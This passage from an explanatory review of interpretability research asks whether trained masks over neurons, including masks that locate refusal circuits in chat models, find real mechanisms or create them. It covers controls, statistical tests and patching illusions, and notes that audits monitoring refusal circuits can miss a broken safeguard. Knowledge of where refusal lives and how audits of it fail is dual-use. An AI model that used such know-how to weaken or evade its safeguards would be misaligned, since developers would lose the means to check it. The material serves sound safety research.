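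Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, calculates XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as a series of logical operations in an average of 535.8 different ways.

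Researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons in which changing the neurons always had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had such matches, so the interventions did not settle which explanation was right.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. These counts probably include many near-duplicates, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so the results for tiny networks don't show how many explanations a chat model would allow.

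*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two masks trained on GPT-2 small for name completion. The second was trained with an added penalty for reusing the first mask's connections. The masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and the model always chose the right name with either one applied. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those kept by at least one mask. Random masks of these sizes would share about 46.

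These two circuits are not simple backups for each other. With the first circuit switched off and everything else left on, accuracy was only 46.2 per cent, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections were still active. The few connections they share may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model outputs zero, in which case mask training may have created it rather than found it.

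There is some evidence that the trained circuits share a core, since removing the chain of three connections described earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. But when the team divided the prompts by the order of the names and trained on each order separately, it found circuits that worked without any of the three connections. So whether a connection is essential can depend on which prompts are treated as the same task.

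The team also measured how much the masks varied when only the random starting point changed. Across 20 masks with an average of 987 connections, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one mask and only 20 appeared in all of them, an overlap the team describes as negligible. But the runs were clearly finding some of the same structure, because 20 random masks of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all, and together they would cover about 15,000.

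The training loss strongly affects this spread. When Edge Pruning matched the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, any two of its circuits for name completion shared at least 34 per cent of their connections. That minimum fell to 6.4 per cent when it trained only on the correct answer. Probably fewer circuits satisfy a loss that covers more of the model's output. Refusal masks trained to match all the next-token probabilities may therefore be more repeatable than masks trained only to produce a refusal.

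*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the logit gap is roughly the sum of contributions from separate connections, one connection that contributes 3 can have the same effect as two others that contribute 2 and 1. A model with tens of thousands of connections has so many subsets of them that some with little overlap will have nearly equal sums. Small differences between the sums don't matter as long as the right answer still has the higher logit. The argument assumes that contributions are roughly additive, which isn't true in Chen and colleagues' AND and OR gates.

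Changing the data also changes the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) created new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from gradient scores overlapped by an average of 56 per cent. Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave an overlap of about 80 per cent.

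Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap much further. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to predict a later end year for a war, the overlap fell to 8.6 per cent in one comparison, although it could not have exceeded 36 per cent because one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28. On name completion, every circuit found in this model was poor, disagreeing with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so differences among them don't show that several good circuits exist.

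Different scoring methods also find different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by integrated gradients and RelP for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent, while those found by integrated gradients for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent.

### Can several circuits all be right?

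One reply is that several valid descriptions can coexist. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but give the same predictions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues make this comparison when discussing their XOR results, and point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* similarly treats each circuit as one of many valid ways to perform the task.

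This reply justifies some uses of refusal masks well. If a developer wants to limit fine-tuning to a few neurons, any circuit that gives the desired result is enough. But a developer who wants to know whether damage to one circuit would disable refusal also needs to know about alternative circuits. The reply is also weaker when two explanations differ on what the same neurons compute, because they may predict different results in a test that nobody has run yet.

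Researchers can report the uncertainty by training several masks and giving the proportion that include each component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 80 per cent across at least 100 resampled datasets. At Edge Pruning's speed on GPT-2 small, training 100 masks would take about three days on one processor. On CodeLlama-13B, it would take almost five months on 32 processors, so for large models researchers would have to train fewer masks or use gradient scores.

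## Whether a mask finds a mechanism or creates one

Mask training searches a vast number of subnetworks for one that scores well. The subnetwork it finds may be the one that normally produces the behaviour, or it may be a new combination that works only because the rest of the model is off. Suppose neuron P adds 5 to the logit gap in favour of refusing on every prompt, and neuron Q subtracts 5. They cancel out in the full model, which detects harmful requests in some other way. A mask trained only on harmful requests could keep P and drop Q, and the resulting circuit would refuse all of them.

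Hand analysis and attribution scores are less likely to create a mechanism, because they mostly measure components while the rest of the model runs normally. Some trained masks have clearly changed what a model does. For example, the refusal circuits in *SafeEvo* refused far more often than the full models did.

### Building a network by deletion

Removing weights can create an ability even in a network that has learned nothing. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes networks that still had their random starting weights and were tested on recognising handwritten digits. They got about 10 per cent of the digits right, which is chance, but did far better once the researchers switched off a well-chosen set of weights.

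Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, repeated this on ImageNet, a much harder test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave each random weight a trainable score and ran the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer. In Wide ResNet-50, a large network, keeping 30 per cent of the random weights gave 73.3 per cent accuracy. This matches a conventionally trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the mask kept. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1 per cent.

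The proposed explanation for why masks can work on random networks is that a large network has so many subnetworks that some will work by chance. Even 24 weights have about 17 million subsets. If each subset independently had a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that none worked would be about 1 in 20 million. Wider networks have far more subsets, and masks on wider random networks did better.

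Masks can also turn random weights into a working transformer. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a German-to-English translator from a single layer of random weights, reusing it at every depth with a different mask. It scored 29.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 34.7 for a trained model. A version with a layer twice as wide and token embeddings from a trained model scored 34.1.

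The masks on random image networks worked best when they kept 30 to 70 per cent of the weights, and did badly as the share approached 0 or 100 per cent. Refusal circuits usually contain only 1 or 2 per cent of a model's neurons, which leaves much less to build with. But a chat model's neurons are already trained, and many of them help to write fluent text, including refusals, so a mask can assemble a working circuit from fewer of them.

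### How much a mask can store

*SafeSeek* switched off 0.79 per cent of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 3,600 neurons. A rough calculation, which does not come from the SafeSeek paper, shows how much freedom such a choice allows:

log₂(number of ways to choose 3,624 neurons from 458,752) ≈ 30,500 bits

The team trained on 100 prompts, so the mask could store about 300 bits per prompt. Recording whether to refuse a prompt takes only one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Many different masks could therefore fit the training prompts, including masks that have little to do with how the model normally refuses.

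The 30,500 bits are an upper limit. Training starts from one setting of the gates and takes a limited number of small steps, so it can reach only some of the possible masks. Each prompt also supplies more than one bit of information if the loss compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

Masks over larger components can store much less information. By the same calculation, choosing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes about 95 bits. A mask over heads is therefore less able to create a behaviour, although in *SafeSeek* such masks were also worse at isolating refusal.

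### What masks learn on untrained models

Cao and colleagues tested how much a mask can learn by itself. They trained masks over neurons on BERT, an early language model from Google, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes. The table gives the scores.

| Task | Mask, trained BERT | Probe, trained BERT | Mask, random BERT | Probe, random BERT |
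|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Masks found more than probes did in the trained model. They learned much less than probes from the random model when finding names, slightly less when identifying grammatical links, and slightly more when identifying parts of speech. When Cao and colleagues kept BERT's trained word embeddings and reset everything else, masks and probes scored within about 1 point of each other on all three tasks. The evidence that masks learn less by themselves therefore comes mainly from the name-finding task.

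Stronger evidence comes from masks with very few gates. A mask with one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices can store only 72 bits, but it still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. Probes got much worse when the researchers limited them to about 20,000 bits. Such a small mask can't have memorised the task, although the 72 bits don't include the output layer, which the researchers trained along with the mask.

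The masks also differed in where they kept weights. In the model with a random encoder (everything except the embeddings), the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers. In trained BERT, they were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for parts of speech, higher for grammatical links and highest for names. If a mask looks the same on a trained and an untrained model, it has probably found little that came from training.

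These findings give only limited reassurance about refusal masks on current models. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight times as many MLP neurons as BERT had gates in the main experiment, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that masks work better on larger random networks. In the 2026 study of speech models, a mask on random weights detected fake speech as well as a mask on the trained model.

An untrained model is also too easy a control for refusal, because it can't write a sentence. A base model, or a chat model from before its safety training, would be a stricter test. If a mask makes that model refuse as reliably as the finished chat model, the mask could be creating much of the behaviour. Many base models already refuse some requests, though, so the result would still need careful interpretation.

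### Controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper describes similar results in AI research, where interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running the full analysis on systems that lack the mechanism being studied.

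For a trained refusal mask, the main controls are these:

| Control | What the researcher does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Trains a mask on the same architecture with random weights | It scores about as well |
| Shuffled labels | Pairs each prompt with the target output of another prompt, then trains a mask | It fits the wrong targets |
| Held-out prompts | Tests the mask on prompts not used in training | The score falls sharply |
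| Random masks | Keeps the same number of components in each layer, chosen at random | They do about as well |
| Complement | Switches the circuit off and leaves everything else on | The model still refuses |
| Repeated seeds | Trains several masks from different starting points | A mask's components don't work in place of another's |

No single control can show whether a mask found a mechanism or created one. Testing on held-out prompts reveals memorisation, but a mask can create an ability that also works on new inputs. Ramanujan and colleagues, for example, measured their 73.3 per cent accuracy on photographs not used for training. Random masks are also a weak comparison. Because they are not optimised, any successfully trained mask should beat them, even one that built the behaviour from random weights. A fairer comparison is with masks given the same amount of training on an untrained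 model or on shuffled labels.

Switching the circuit off comes closest to testing the objection directly, because a model that normally refuses by another route should still refuse. *SafeSeek* ran this test and refusals fell sharply, but most of the components it switched off were not in its small refusal circuit. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the small circuit existed as a working unit before training.

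Masks that differ between random seeds do not prove that mask training created the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found for one group of tokens also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also worked, so the circuits evidently performed the same computation.

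Controls also need to be repeated. If a researcher trains 20 control masks and none scores as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of such a result if the real model were no different from the controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several controls take at most one forward pass, but each control for a trained mask needs its own round of mask training. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit from Seth and colleagues, helps with some of this work by providing matched baselines and six kinds of test for circuits from 13 different search methods.

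### Testing whether a circuit is real

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They set three strict requirements:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower. They allowed a probability between 40 and 60 per cent.
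- **Independence:** With the circuit switched off, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

They tested six circuits, none of which came from a trained mask. Two were in compiled toy transformers with known circuits. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

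| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later end year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Even the well-studied name-completion circuit failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections, and about half of those in the end-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections.

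Removing any of the four circuits found in trained transformers did more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But for name completion and end years, removing the circuit also did more harm than ablating the whole model. This happened with counterfactual ablation but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

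The equivalence test would be useful for trained masks because it penalises a circuit that shows a behaviour more strongly than the model does. The *SafeEvo* circuits would probably fail it. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference or relationship, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

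### An illusion in patching

Optimisation can also mislead researchers who look for a direction in a model's activations rather than a set of components. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that change an activation along a single direction that gradient descent has chosen for its effect on the output. They found that such a patch can change the output by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

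Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron = x

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run where the input is 5. Patching the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along a direction that weights the first two neurons equally changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works by taking the difference between the runs from the first neuron, which has no effect, and transferring it to the second, which is normally 0.

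Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in how GPT-2 small completes names. They looked for directions that represent which name comes first, and measured how much patching each one reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent means the model no longer prefers either name. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect the output of an MLP block and patched again.

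| What they patched | Reduction | After removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | Not applicable |
| Trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly helped the model give the right answer, even though the direction in that block had seemed important. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that normally doesn't affect the block's output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, and it lay between two groups of heads that, according to the earlier hand analysis, write and read this information.

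Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their group includes the developers of the method Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. They argue that these patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information, and that the check can reject a correct answer. When they removed the disconnected part from the third neuron's direction in the copying network, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

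That calculation doesn't scale the shortened direction back to length 1. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

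The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. The patch in the MLP block made the model switch to the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that it found nothing, and compare this rate with about 85 per cent in their own research on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently moves the logits halfway is still important. On either view, the direction in the MLP block is not where the model normally stores the information.

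A mask over neurons can separate parts that normally cancel, as with neurons P and Q, even though it can't isolate an arbitrary direction. Makelov and colleagues describe their illusion similarly, as a patch that changes one of two directions whose effects usually cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter, adversarial test for parameter decomposition. That test would expose such a circuit, because partly restoring Q would weaken the refusal.

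### From a location to an explanation

Even a mask that passes every control shows only where a behaviour happens. Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into the "where", a set of components, and the "what", an algorithm that those components carry out. In their example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, a list of the active neurons would give the "where". The "what" would be that some of these neurons detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final one checks that there are four right angles.

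The algorithm and the network must also agree at each step. Running part of the network and then reading off the result should give the same answer as reading off the earlier values and running that part of the algorithm. For refusal, a researcher could turn a mask into an explanation in four steps:

1. Give each part a role. For example, group A detects a dangerous subject, group B detects a request for instructions, and group C triggers a refusal when both are active.
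2. Make a prediction about new inputs. On a question about the history of explosives, A should be active and B inactive, so the model should answer.
3. Copy B's activations from a request for a pie recipe into the history question. If the explanation is right, the model should now refuse.
4. Repeat this with many pairs of prompts and report how often the model does what the explanation predicts.

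The last figure is called interchange intervention accuracy. Swaps are most informative when rival explanations predict different results. For instance, if only group A detects requests to make dangerous things, copying B's activations should change nothing.

This second stage can also create the match it is meant to detect. Researchers often train a function called an alignment map to match the activations to the steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on name completion using maps on language models with random weights. They also found matches in small trained models that could not do the task.

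Most researchers avoid this problem by using linear maps, but that assumes the model stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues did find a difference between trained and untrained models, since simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. A researcher could apply the same idea to masks by comparing how few gates a mask needs on a trained model and on a control.

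### Whether location is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model, which people should judge by how well it helps them predict and control a network. On this view, a list of components can be enough for some purposes, such as choosing which parts of the network to fine-tune.

However, fine-tuning can give good results even when the location is wrong. Makelov and colleagues found that editing a model's weights can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model does not store the fact in those weights. This is not a problem for a developer who only wants the edit to work.

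Whether the mask found or created the mechanism matters much more in an audit. Suppose a developer monitors a refusal circuit to check whether an update has weakened the model's safeguards. If mask training created the circuit, the circuit could stay intact while the mechanism the model normally uses breaks down, and the developer would get no warning. An audit therefore needs good evidence that the mask found the normal mechanism, though it may not need an account of what every neuron there computes.

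The opposing view is that locating a mechanism, however accurately, does not amount to understanding it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability set out to recover the algorithms that networks have learned, and a mask does not describe one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, far fewer than the 3,600 neurons in a mask like SafeSeek's. A list of neurons is no basis for predicting whether a model will refuse a harmful request written in a form that was missing from the training prompts. An explanation with a tested role for each part would at least allow a prediction.
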